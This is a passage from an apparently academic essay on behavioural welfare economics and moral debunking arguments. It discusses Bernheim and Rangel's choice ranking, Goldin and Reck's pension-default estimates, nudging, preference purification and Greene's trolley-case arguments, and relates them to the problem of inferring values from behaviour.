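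The researchers admit that sixteen failures in a row would drive most real users away, and they argue against fabricating outcomes for users. The method also needs an outcome, such as a payout, that is good or bad regardless of what the user thinks of it, and "bias" in this work means misperceiving that outcome. Someone could give the smoker some cigarettes without nicotine, with her consent but without telling her which ones, and ask how much she enjoyed each. If she could not tell the difference, she would learn that she was wrong about what nicotine does for her, though she might still value the ten minutes on the terrace.

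## Trusting choices made under good conditions

Economists who evaluate policies rarely know what people wanted. They have records of what people chose, and they know that defaults, wording and timing affected many of those choices. Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out from these records what makes people better off, and governments increasingly act on its answers. According to List, Rodemeier and colleagues, governments in more than 200 jurisdictions now have units that use reminders, default rules and similar devices to change what people do. Much of the field relies on the idea that choices deserve more trust when the person making them was informed, unhurried and not swayed by how the options were presented. An observer who could pick out those choices might learn what the smoker values without modelling all of her errors.

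### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin with all of a person's choices and separate the options from the frame. For them, a frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the evaluator does not treat as relevant to how good the options are. Defaults, the order of a list and the time of day are typical examples. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer:

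x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every set of options X containing both x and y, and every frame d

Here C(X, d) is what the person chooses from X in frame d.

Suppose the smoker can abstain tonight, smoke a cigarette, or smoke the same cigarette at twice the price. At breakfast she chooses to abstain, but after dinner she smokes the cheaper cigarette. She never buys the more expensive cigarette when she could have the cheaper one, so the cheaper one ranks above it. Abstaining and smoking the cheaper cigarette can't be ranked, because she has chosen each over the other.

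Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, she could not choose any of them when offered only those three, but she has to choose something. They also prove that no finer ranking is consistent with every choice. A ranking that puts x above y where P* does not must contradict at least one choice of y when x was available.

They adopt the view that choices guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", so they do not claim that the choices reveal an underlying preference. At this stage, they require an observer only to decide which features of a situation are frames.

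A method that never overrules a choice leaves many options unranked. Suppose that mentioning an arbitrary number beforehand can move the most a shopper will pay for a bottle of wine anywhere between $10 and $30. The method ranks buying the bottle above not buying it at any price below $10, and ranks not buying it higher at any price above $30. At $20, neither option ranks above the other. If the shop breaks her bottle, more than $30 is certainly enough compensation and less than $10 certainly isn't, but the method doesn't determine whether an amount in between is enough.

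Under P*, a change of frame alone never counts as an improvement. Anyone whose choice changes with the frame has chosen each option over the other, so the two are unranked. If a firm starts enrolling its employees in a pension plan by default and thousands more of them join, we cannot conclude from P* that any of them is better off.

The ranking is coarsest for decisions about the distant future. Suppose someone counts everything that isn't immediate at 95% of its value, and each period is a day. Offered 100 units of some benefit tomorrow, they will settle for 95 today. A day earlier, they can foresee this, so they will accept 95% of 95, or about 90. Extending this back a year gives a sequence of offers in which they take less than a millionth of a unit immediately, although they could have held out for the 100. One such sequence is enough to prevent 100 units in a year from ranking above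 a millionth of a unit now for this person. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may be useful for procrastination over a few days but not for retirement saving.

Deciding what counts as a frame is also difficult. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the choice on the person's behalf and checking which features stay the same. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. But if a woman chooses a car after dinner, the description "chosen by her after dinner" would no longer be true if an assistant chose it for her, so the time of choice belongs to the frame.

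The donor is a harder case. Suppose he sends $20 in reply to a letter that names a sick child and $5 in reply to one that describes the same child without a name. If a trustee gave the money for him, the child would still have a name, but the donor might never learn it. An analyst who treats the name as part of the frame concludes that the donor has reversed himself, and leaves $20 and $5 unranked. An analyst who believes that knowing someone's name creates an obligation to them sees two different options and no reversal. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to draw the line between frame and option in different places, and say that their framework at least shows where analysts disagree, which here is over the moral question of whether knowing a name creates an obligation.

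### Deleting suspect choices

To make their ranking less coarse, Bernheim and Rangel propose deleting some choices from the record before ranking anything. Each deletion can only make the ranking finer, since a deleted choice can no longer conflict with another, but the deletions are hard to justify.

Bernheim and Rangel mainly justify disregarding a choice on the grounds that the person misperceived the options. Suppose a man picks x when someone describes the alternatives aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he read the written part in a dark room, most of us would go by his choice of x. Similarly, American visitors to Britain often get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, even though they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation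 and contradicted by the person's choices in other situations. On this definition, the error lies in how the person understood the options, not in what they chose given that understanding.

They apply this to addiction. In earlier work, they drew on neuroscience to argue that the brain has a system for learning which cues predict rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive substance makes this system malfunction when cues associated with the substance are present. They therefore set aside choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. In the smoker's case, they would discard the choice made after dinner and keep the one made at breakfast, which ranks abstaining above smoking.

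This method can distinguish two smokers whose evenings look identical, which the Boltzmann formula could not do. Suppose each woman is offered a box at breakfast that will keep her cigarettes locked up until the next morning. The woman who cannot resist the craving may well take it. The woman who likes smoking, and tells her sister otherwise to keep the peace, will probably decline it if her sister isn't watching, so she still counts as preferring to smoke after the after-dinner choices are deleted.

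It can do so only because of two premises. The first is that a choice based on misread information should not count. This is a normative assumption, though nearly everybody makes it about their own choices. The second is that a craving is a misreading, which is partly a matter of fact. If the cigarette is regularly less enjoyable than the craving led her to expect, her forecasts are wrong. If it is as good as she expected, the case for calling her choice misinformed is much weaker, however strong the craving was. Her objection to it on Sunday would then have to rest on something else, such as her health.

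Some people would delete the breakfast choice instead, because they think a person appreciates a reward properly only in the moment and thinks about it too abstractly from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel describe this argument and conclude that we cannot tell from patterns of choice alone who is right.

Asking the smoker which of her choices ought to count only produces another choice made in another situation, and preferring it to the original two requires a reason to trust it more. The question has to come before the cigarette, so she answers it at a distance from the moment of smoking, as she did at breakfast. Asking her which of those answers to trust raises the same difficulty. Counting her choices does not help either. She may resolve to abstain twenty times for every cigarette she smokes, but the number of occasions depends on how one divides up the day, and a person may see most clearly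 in a rare situation.

### People whom the default does not move

If some people choose well in every situation, there is no need to identify which situations lead to good choices. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) look for people whose choices do not depend on how the options are framed, and trust those choices.

Suppose a firm assigns its new employees at random to one of two arrangements. Some are in the pension plan unless they opt out, and 80% of these end up in it. The others are out of the plan unless they opt in, and 50% of these join. Nobody faces both arrangements, so no record shows which employees would have chosen differently. Goldin and Reck nevertheless infer that 50% would join under either default, 20% would stay out under either, and 30% go along with whichever default they get. Of the 70% who choose consistently, the share who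 want the plan is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71

The reasoning is that somebody who acts *against* a default cannot be following it. The 50% who opt in are therefore all people who want the plan, and the 20% who opt out are all people who don't. This takes four assumptions:

- The default has no bearing on which option is better for anyone.
- Which default an employee gets has nothing to do with how that employee would choose.
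- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- Nobody rebels, by joining when they have to opt in but leaving when they have to opt out.

Random assignment guarantees the assumption about who gets which default. The assumption about rebels is harder to check, because up to 20% of these employees could be rebels without changing the two figures the firm observes. If some are, the share of consistent choosers who want the plan would be at least 71% and could be as high as 100%, so most of them would still want it. But the share of *all* employees who want the plan could be as low as 30%, even though at least half of them join under either default.

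The assumption that consistent choosers choose what they prefer fails if a bias affects them in the same way under both defaults. If an employee stays out of a pension under both defaults because next month's rent always seems more pressing than old age, the method concludes that they do not want a pension. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would then infer the wrong preferences from choices, as ordinary revealed preference does.

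The whole approach depends on the assumption that the default has no bearing on which option is better. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't influenced by a frame, because the season changes which is nicer. A default could matter in the same way if employees took it as advice from an employer who knows more about pensions than they do. Goldin and Reck have some evidence against this. At the firm they studied, employees who had not been automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to the new default rate, though they might have if they had taken it as advice.

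Enrolment figures alone could not establish the assumption, though, because it concerns what gives people a reason to choose. It is easy to accept for pensions but disputed for charity. Suppose 60% of people give when an appeal names the child and 40% give when it doesn't. These figures fit two interpretations. If the name is only a frame, the 20% whom it sways show a framing effect, and half of the people who make the same choice with either appeal want to give. If the name is a reason to give, those 20% have responded to a reason and there is no framing effect to remove.

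### The other 30 per cent

The 71% describes only the employees whom the default does not move, and a firm choosing a default mostly wants to know about the other 30%. The share of the whole workforce that wants the plan is 80% if all of that 30% want it and 50% if none do. Assuming that they resemble the rest gives 71% again, but people who follow defaults may differ from people who don't in ways that affect whether they want the plan.

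Goldin and Reck show how much this affects a real estimate, using records from a large American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in 1998. Before the switch, 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan, and afterwards 85.9% did. By the same formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted the plan. The table gives Goldin and Reck's estimates for the remaining 36.8% and for the workforce as a whole.

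| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want the plan | Share of all employees who want it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little to gain by choosing | 56.1% | 69.2% |

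The adjustments lower the estimates because better-paid employees were both more consistent and more likely to want the plan. Some of the difference in demand seems sensible, because employees lost the employer's contributions if they left within two years, and the groups in which fewer people wanted the plan also had more people leave in that time. This is some evidence for treating the choices of consistent employees as preferences.

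The method can go badly wrong when applied to smokers. Suppose that, of a hundred smokers, 50 would choose to smoke and 20 would choose to abstain whether they are asked at breakfast or after dinner. The other 30 are like our smoker, who abstains at breakfast and gives in after dinner. By the formula, 71% of the consistent ones prefer smoking. Extending this figure to the 30 would make it likely that she prefers smoking too. But she is in that group because she makes a resolution every morning and breaks it every night, whereas many of the consistent smokers have stopped making resolutions. The cause of her inconsistency is probably connected with what she values. The choices of the 50 are not a safe guide either, since some of them may smoke at both times only because their craving starts at breakfast.

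### What a planner could learn

A nudge is a change of frame that a planner makes to improve people's choices without taking any option away. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask whether a planner could ever learn enough about one person to choose the right nudge. They assume a favorable case, in which the planner can watch the person under every frame and already knows how the person makes decisions, but doesn't know what the person wants.

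How much a planner can learn from a person's choices depends on how the person decides. A shopper might be satisfied with either of her two favourite jackets and buy whichever she sees first. A planner who shows her the jackets in every possible order will discover which two she likes, but not which of the two she likes better, and so cannot tell which to show her first.

Suppose a search engine shows an online shopper two of the four jackets on its first page and the other two on the next. She buys the one she likes better of those in stock on the first page, and turns to the next page only if both have sold out. When the black and blue jackets are on the first page, her purchases as stock varies show that she prefers black to blue and green to red. When black and red are on the first page, they show that she prefers black to red and green to blue. Black and green must be her two favourites,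 so they belong on the first page. The planner has found the best arrangement in two steps without learning whether she prefers black or green.

Benkert and Netzer prove that some set of observations will identify a person's best frame exactly when some set would identify the person's whole preference, although the planner may be able to stop before learning all of it. They also show that the planner cannot even rule out a bad frame if each new frame completely erases the effect of the one before. This is true of the first shopper and of a person who always takes the default. If the 30% follow defaults in this way, watching them for longer will not reveal what they want. Where learning is possible, it may be slow. In the worst case, it takes 23 observations for a person choosing among four options and 3,628,799 for a person choosing among ten.

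These results assume that the planner knows how the person decides. Benkert and Netzer give a small example of what happens when the planner doesn't, and it fits the smoker. On one theory, she acts on her values at breakfast and against them after dinner, and on the other she does the reverse. Both theories predict that she will resolve to abstain and then smoke, but she values abstaining on the first and smoking on the second. This is the same ambiguity as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with only two options, two frames and two quite sensible theories of how she decides. A planner who believes one of the theories can easily find the best frame, but observing her choices will not show which theory to believe.

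Benkert and Netzer also consider using no theory of mistakes and applying Bernheim and Rangel's ranking without discarding any choices. Under that ranking, no frame is better than any other. They add that economists have always needed an assumption beyond the choice data to connect choice with welfare, even when they took people to be perfectly rational.

### Whether anything lies underneath

Goldin and Reck, like Benkert and Netzer, suppose that people have a preference that frames distort. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" to mean treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes each person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.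 They find no basis in psychology for such an agent and little evidence of the preferences it is supposed to have.

Even if the smoker knows all the medical facts, pays full attention and takes as long as she likes to decide, she may want a cigarette at nine in the evening and not want one at breakfast. Good reasoning can correct her beliefs about lung cancer, but there is no obvious reason it should make her desires the same at every hour. If it does not, "what she would choose if she reasoned correctly" describes two different choices.

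The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned each of these criticisms of purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’*, accepting that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The Econ within or the Econ above* accepts that an inner rational agent would be implausible, but argues that purification does not need one. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is the result of holding someone's attitudes to a standard, so it need not already exist inside the person. This removes the implausible psychology and makes the normative premise easier to see, because somebody has to choose the standard. The smoker could make her attitudes fit together either by giving up cigarettes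 or by giving up her resolutions.

Bernheim and Rangel can answer the objection more directly, since they never assumed a hidden preference. The tourist who steps in front of a bus has misjudged where the traffic is, whether or not he has an inner rational agent. Goldin and Reck can keep part of their claim. They note that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth respecting can use only the 71% and draw no conclusion about the 30%.

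*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to a choice between two principles. Under normative context-independence, what is good for a person does not vary with the context. Under consumer sovereignty, the person's own choices decide what is good for them. The principles don't conflict as long as people choose the same thing in every context. When their choices vary with context, an economist has to decide which principle to use to infer what is good for them, and data about their choices can't settle which one is right.

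Whitman and Rizzo (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, complain that when economists find a conflict within a person, they predictably favour one side, usually the one that society approves of more. For example, people evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and some economists infer that people now eat too much of it. Whitman and Rizzo reply that people do want sugar, wherever the taste came from, and that it makes sense to eat more of something when it is cheap. Critics have objected that if every inconsistency is acceptable, nobody ever makes a mistake. Whitman and Rizzo answer that they are only agnostic about whether people are irrational, because facts about behaviour do not prove that they are.

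They do allow for something like the struggling smoker. Addiction might be a dead end that a person reaches through a series of individually reasonable steps. Or she might never weigh her two desires against each other, and instead act on each at different times. On that second account, her mistake is failing to weigh them, and an outsider need not say which ought to win. This description is attractive, but it still relies on the standard that she ought to weigh her desires, which a woman content to want different things at different times might reject.

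### Giving up the search for mistakes

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended the traditional approach in a 2008 essay, reject the whole enterprise. They hold that economics explains and predicts choices, and that evidence from psychology or brain scans matters to it only when it helps with that. In their view, "welfare" in an economic model is another name for what people choose, and improving people's goals is a job for a therapist.

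As an account of what economists should study, this may avoid any normative premise, but it does so by leaving the shopping assistant's question unanswered. The assistant has to order the cigarettes or leave them off, and if it orders them because she chose them last night, it relies on the premise that last night's choice is the one to respect. *Behavioral Welfare Paradox* draws the opposite lesson from the failure of revealed preference, arguing that policymakers who want to change behaviour can rely only on moral arguments and should recognise that they are doing so. That seems about right for the donor but too strong for the tourist, whom we can pull back from the road because we know some facts about traffic and can safely assume that he would like to live.

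Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, argues that economists should ask what people have the opportunity to do instead of whether their preferences are satisfied. By this standard, an economy does well if people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for at the time, even if their wants are inconsistent from one day to the next. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden means this to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the foundation of economics, which roughly means recommending arrangements that each person could agree to instead of adding up benefits as a detached observer. Thoma (2020) finds his critique of purification powerful and asks how economists can keep to an anti-paternalist ideal when people's choices shift with the context.

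The opportunity standard avoids one premise that all the other proposals need, because nobody has to decide which of the smoker's choices are errors. Under this standard, the shop should sell both cigarettes and nicotine patches. But the standard adds the premise that being able to do what one wants at the time is valuable even when one will regret it, and many smokers would dispute this about cigarettes. It also has trouble with the lockable box. Selling her the box at breakfast gives her an opportunity she wants, but the box is meant to take away an opportunity she will want after dinner. To say whether the box increases her opportunity, we would have to decide whether to side with her at breakfast or after dinner.

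## How debunking arguments pick out moral errors

Moral philosophers also have a tradition of trusting judgments that people make under good conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against our *considered judgments*, which are roughly those we make when we are calm, informed and disinterested. He set aside judgments in which we have little confidence, those we make while upset or frightened, and those we make when we stand to gain from one answer.

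Considered judgments are the starting point for *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting judgments, principles and background theories until they support one another. Suppose the donor thinks he was right to send $20 for one named child and $10 for eight unnamed ones, but also believes that every child's health matters equally. He could change his mind about the gifts, or he could decide that the principle applies only to governments and that private people may have favourites. A theory of what strangers owe each other might help him choose. He may revise anything in this process, including his initial judgments.

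The filter sorts errors from evidence before this adjustment begins. If a photograph of the child upset the donor, the filter removes the judgment he made while looking at it and keeps the one he made the next morning. Someone who thinks that people come to understand a child's illness through pity would do the opposite. The requirement of disinterest can be disputed in a similar way, because it discounts what a tenant thinks about evictions, and a tenant may know better than anyone what an eviction does to a family. Rawls defended these conditions on the grounds that they favour good judgment on any subject. Accountants and referees probably do judge worse when they are angry or have money at stake, and we can check their work. We have no comparable way to check moral judgments, so the filter depends on the premise that anger and self-interest distort them too. Few people would reject that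 premise, but it doesn't come from observing moral judgments.

Some errors also pass through the filter. Someone who grew up in a slave-owning society might calmly approve of slavery while knowing the facts and owning no slaves. Critics of such a judgment often point to its causes.

### From causes to errors

In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of a debunking argument:

1. **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why someone holds a moral belief.
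2. **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track moral truth.
3. **Conclusion:** the belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend on what is true. If a man believes that a horse will win because he dreamt it, his belief is unjustified, since dreams do not depend on who will win, though the horse may still win. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, stress that a debunking argument removes someone's grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

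Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, discusses an example from the psychologist Joshua Greene. Research shows that juries in death-penalty cases are sensitive to race. They ought not to be, so at least some of their decisions are bad. Observing juries can establish that they are sensitive to race, but not that they ought not to be. The second claim is a moral one, and readers may overlook it because almost all of them accept it. Kumar and May argue that every debunking argument in ethics needs a premise like this, and that experiments cannot justify it.

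### Pushing a man off a bridge

Greene's best-known argument concerns a more contested judgment. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can save them by hitting a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

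Refusing to push is typical of deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better results. Consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, easily justify approving of the switch. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) describes the brain-scanning experiments behind Greene's argument. Regions associated with emotion were more active when people considered harm done "up close and personal", and regions associated with reasoning were more active when they considered more remote harm. Greene proposed in 2008 that deontology and consequentialism are the visible parts of two patterns of thinking that are far older than the philosophers who defend these theories.

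In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested which features of the footbridge case people react to. They gave people in New York and Boston one of four versions of the case. In each, a bystander called Joe can kill a workman to save five others.

| What Joe does | Near the victim | Touches him | Uses personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
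| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No |
| Opens the trapdoor from a distance | No | No | No |

An agent uses *personal force* when the force that hits the victim comes from his own muscles. Personal force lowered people's ratings of how acceptable the act was by about 0.4 standard deviations, while distance and touching made no significant difference. In another story, an agent can rescue five drowning people only by removing a passenger from a speedboat, and the passenger can't swim. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "permissible", people gave an average of 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger out by hand, 2.33 when he used an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back.

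Personal force mattered only when the agent intended the harm. In one version, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach the switch, and a man is in the way. People who read that Joe runs into the man and knocks him to his death rated the act about as acceptable as cases without personal force. People who read that Joe pushes the man aside rated it significantly less acceptable.

The philosopher Peter Singer offered an evolutionary explanation of such reactions. For most of human history people lived in small groups, where they could attack each other only by means such as hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed quick emotional responses to such violence. A switch that kills at a distance triggers no such response. Singer argued that it shouldn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years. Greene argued similarly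 that deontological intuitions reflect morally irrelevant factors and so are unlikely to track moral truth. Both concluded that we should discount those intuitions and keep the consequentialist ones.

Singer thought this also discredited reflective equilibrium, since a method that fits principles to intuitions may preserve errors in those intuitions. But someone seeking reflective equilibrium can include findings about the causes of intuitions among the background theories. Greene (2016) calls the goal a "double-wide reflective equilibrium", which incorporates scientific self-knowledge into moral reflection.

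Some experimental participants agree that force is irrelevant once they notice its influence on them. Cushman and Greene (2011) quote one who wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". But the indirect method seems to be what fooled this participant. If so, the lesson is that killing someone by pulling a line is worse than it looks, which doesn't support the idea that pushing is better than it looks.

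### Where the moral premise comes in

Berker argues that the brain scans contribute nothing to the case against deontological intuitions. He begins by setting aside three arguments that rely on psychology or evolution. The first is that we should dismiss deontological intuitions because they are emotional, but many philosophers think emotions help people recognise what matters, and the scans also linked one emotional region to consequentialist answers. The second is that the emotional process is a crude shortcut. Tversky and Kahneman could identify shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they knew the correct answers, but the correct answers in ethics are in dispute. The third is that we should dismiss deontological intuitions because they are products of evolution, but presumably so are consequentialist intuitions, directly or indirectly, and so is our ability to do mathematics.

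That leaves the argument Greene and Singer mainly rely on:

- The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to how personal a harm is.
- How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
- So these intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant and, unlike consequentialist intuitions, carry no weight.

Berker points out that the argument is just as good without the word "emotional". It would also be just as good if the intuitions had a different evolutionary history, or if a single mental faculty produced both kinds of intuition. The argument depends on which features of an act people respond to and whether those features are morally relevant, and brain scans cannot show whether they are relevant.

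Berker imagines the best possible evidence from neuroscience. Suppose the brain region that is active when people commit a certain logical fallacy is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. Nobody would start killing infants because of this. If the judgment turned out to rest on the same fallacy, the fallacy would be our reason to doubt it, and the scan would only have suggested where to look.

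Describing what people respond to is also difficult. Greene and colleagues first proposed that people object to starting a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample, in which five people sit on a giant rotating tray in the trolley's path. Pushing the tray swings them to safety, but the tray hits and kills a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the pusher starts a new threat. Greene later accepted that the first proposal was wrong.

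Personal force was a later proposal, and Berker objects that nobody had tested some obvious cases, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards. Berker also suggests that people object to pushing because they doubt that it would save the five. Greene and colleagues found that people who expected the plan to go badly rated it lower, but the effect of personal force remained after they adjusted for those expectations.

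A more accurate description of what an intuition responds to may also make the moral premise harder to accept. Nearly everyone agrees that using one's own muscles rather than a machine makes no moral difference in itself. But the experiments found an effect of force only where the agent also intended the harm. Kumar and May note that harming someone purposely, actively and with one's own body is close to the legal notion of battery, which many people think is morally important. A deontologist can also reply that consequentialist intuitions go wrong too, because they ignore the difference between sacrificing something for oneself and having someone else sacrifice it. Choosing between these objections means taking a side in the original dispute between consequentialism and deontology.

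### Trading a hard question for an easier one

In *From neural 'is' to moral 'ought'*, Greene (2003) sharply distinguishes what is from what ought to be, and argues only that science can prompt people to re-evaluate their moral views. He never claimed that science could do without a moral premise. He circulated working notes in reply to Berker's article, then published a revised argument in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014). In effect, he answers that science lets us replace a hard moral question with an easier one.

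In one example, Joe and Jane are siblings whose families separated them in childhood. They meet as adults, fall in love and take precautions against having children. It is hard to say whether they are doing something wrong. But suppose scientists find that we are inclined to condemn them because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects. It is easier to say whether we should rely on that response when birth defects are not an issue and we have no other reason to condemn the couple. Greene thinks we clearly should not.

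Lott objects that the argument depends entirely on the clause "we have no other reason." If we have a good reason to condemn the couple, it remains good wherever our feeling came from. If we looked for one and found none, we should probably stop condemning them, with or without a theory of evolution. This seems right for anyone who thinks a moral judgment needs a reason we can state. But many philosophers treat a strong intuition as some evidence in itself, and most people would struggle to give a further reason why pointless cruelty is wrong. For these philosophers, the cause of an intuition matters because it affects how strong that evidence is.

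Greene's revised case against deontology makes a similar trade. Greene argues that we should rely less on automatic reactions when we face an "unfamiliar" problem, one with which evolution, culture and our own lives have given us too little experience. Automatic reactions work well only after trial and error has shaped them, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if we had reliable ones about an unfamiliar problem. Greene suggests that a problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural changes or if people disagree about it but agree on the facts. Trolley cases qualify, and automatic reactions mainly support the refusal to push, so we should trust that refusal less.

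Kumar and May accept that we should distrust reactions to problems we have too little experience with, but doubt that this covers deontological intuitions in general. Intuitions about autonomy and self-respect, for instance, arguably show what is wrong with slavery. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the notion of unfamiliarity itself. Answering Greene's easier question also still requires a moral premise. Trial and error improves a reaction only by the standard that determines what counts as an error. Evolution favours whatever helps people leave descendants, and a culture favours what its members approve of. To expect experience to make our reactions morally better, we have to assume that evolution and culture favour roughly the right things.

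### The regress

If a debunking argument always needs a moral premise, a critic can ask where that premise came from. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that this starts a regress. To show that a process fails to track moral truth, a debunker relies on some moral judgments. But the debunker has just shown that moral judgments can have disreputable causes, so the debunker should check the ones used in the argument too. Checking them means showing that they come from a process that does track moral truth, which takes further moral judgments, and so on. Rini compares this to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. We watch what it pounces on, but we have to rely on our own judgments about which things are spiders.

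Yeo's *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* changes the example. Suppose there are two boxes, one red and one green, and one holds a spider and the other a ball of dust. We don't know which is where, but we know that neither moves between trials and that the cat always pounces on what it takes to be a spider. Over many trials, the cat pounces on each box half the time. Whichever box holds the spider, the cat is right only half the time, so we can tell that it is unreliable without knowing where the spider is.

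Knowing that a feature makes no moral difference is the ethical equivalent of knowing that the contents stay put. If someone's judgment of an act changes when only that feature changes, and they have learned nothing relevant from the change, one of their two judgments is mistaken. This argument works well for the order in which people read about cases, because it is hard to see how an act could be wrong only when read about first. Yeo thinks we may know that order is irrelevant just by understanding what morality is. But many people who seem to understand morality well deny that a victim's name, or the way an agent inflicts a harm, is irrelevant.

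Yeo also argues that a regress would usually weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose new evidence adds 0.1 to our justification for the premise that a process is unreliable. A fraction D of this becomes a loss of trust in the judgments the argument attacks. A fraction S of that loss spreads to the judgments behind the premise, because they are similar. Finally, a fraction B of *that* loss comes back to the premise itself. The premise has then gained

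0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the gain is 0.065. It falls to zero only if all three fractions are 1. Repeating the loop restores some of the loss, since a weaker premise does less damage, and the gain settles at about 0.074. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the example shows that doubt about one's own premises need not cancel an argument that depends on them.

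Yeo argues that we should rely on some moral judgments to test others, as an optometrist relies on their own eyes to test somebody else's. A debunking argument exposes a conflict among our own beliefs, and we should resolve it in favour of the ones we have more reason to trust. Yeo tentatively suggests that the argument succeeds when the judgments behind it are sufficiently justified and better justified than the ones it attacks. This answers the regress by accepting that we must use some moral judgments to check others without first having checked them in the same way.

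### Why narrow arguments do better

Kumar and May argue that attempts to debunk many moral beliefs at once face a dilemma. The debunker has to identify a cause that is both defective and the main basis of the beliefs, but clearly defective causes tend to have small effects. In *Defending Moral Judgment*, May describes such influences as "either substantial or defective, but not both".

Disgust illustrates both sides of the dilemma. If a foul smell in the room makes people judge an unrelated act more harshly, their disgust is a bad basis for the judgment. But such disgust shifts ratings only slightly in experiments, and Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect after correcting for overestimates in the published literature. Disgust at the act itself may have a much larger influence, but it can be a response to something that really is bad about the act, such as hypocrisy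 or cheating.

Evolution has probably had a large influence on morality, including by making people care about fairness, loyalty and the suffering of others. To call this influence defective, a debunker has to claim that fairness and suffering have little to do with moral truth. That is much harder to believe than the claim that natural selection operates without regard to morality.

Narrower arguments avoid the dilemma by focusing on why people judge two similar cases differently. Psychologists can rarely identify everything behind a judgment, but they can change one feature of a case and see whether people's answers change. If a morally irrelevant feature makes the difference, people have no good reason to treat the two cases differently. Kumar and May use a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted about 65% of requests after a meal and almost none just before one. A judge's hunger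 has no bearing on whether a prisoner deserves parole. If the study is right (Kumar and May warn against relying on a single one), the judges are too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full, but the data can't show which.

The same restriction applies to the trolley cases. If the only difference between pushing the man and hitting the switch is morally irrelevant, we can consistently approve of both or condemn both. To choose between these options, we need more confidence in one judgment than in the other. Singer's argument about famine relies on such a difference in confidence. Most people think that they must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but may ignore starving children abroad. An experiment by Jay Musen suggests that physical distance explains the difference, and most people think distance is morally irrelevant. If we are surer that we must save the drowning child than that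 we may ignore the distant ones, we should conclude that we must help both.

### Moral truth in place of the reward function

Debunkers face much the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Let M be the moral truth, written as a complete list of which acts are right and wrong in which circumstances. Let J be the full pattern of a person's moral judgments. Between them stands d, the *distortion*, which is whatever determines how the person's judgments relate to the moral truth, including the case where it distorts nothing:

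d(M) = J

This has the same form as p(R) = π, and Theorem 1 applies here too, so for any moral truth and any set of judgments, some distortion would produce those judgments from that truth. The donor's judgment that the named child has the stronger claim is therefore consistent with at least four accounts.

| Decomposition | The moral truth | What the distortion does |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The named child has the stronger claim | Nothing |
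| Swayed | All the children have equal claims | Makes a name feel like a claim |
| Indifferent | Anything at all | Produces this judgment regardless |
| Contrary | The unnamed children have the stronger claim | Reverses the truth |

Most disputes about such judgments are between people who accept the accurate account and people who accept the swayed one, but some philosophers take the indifferent account seriously. Evolutionary debunkers apply it to morality as a whole when they argue that natural selection would have given us our present moral beliefs whether or not they were true.

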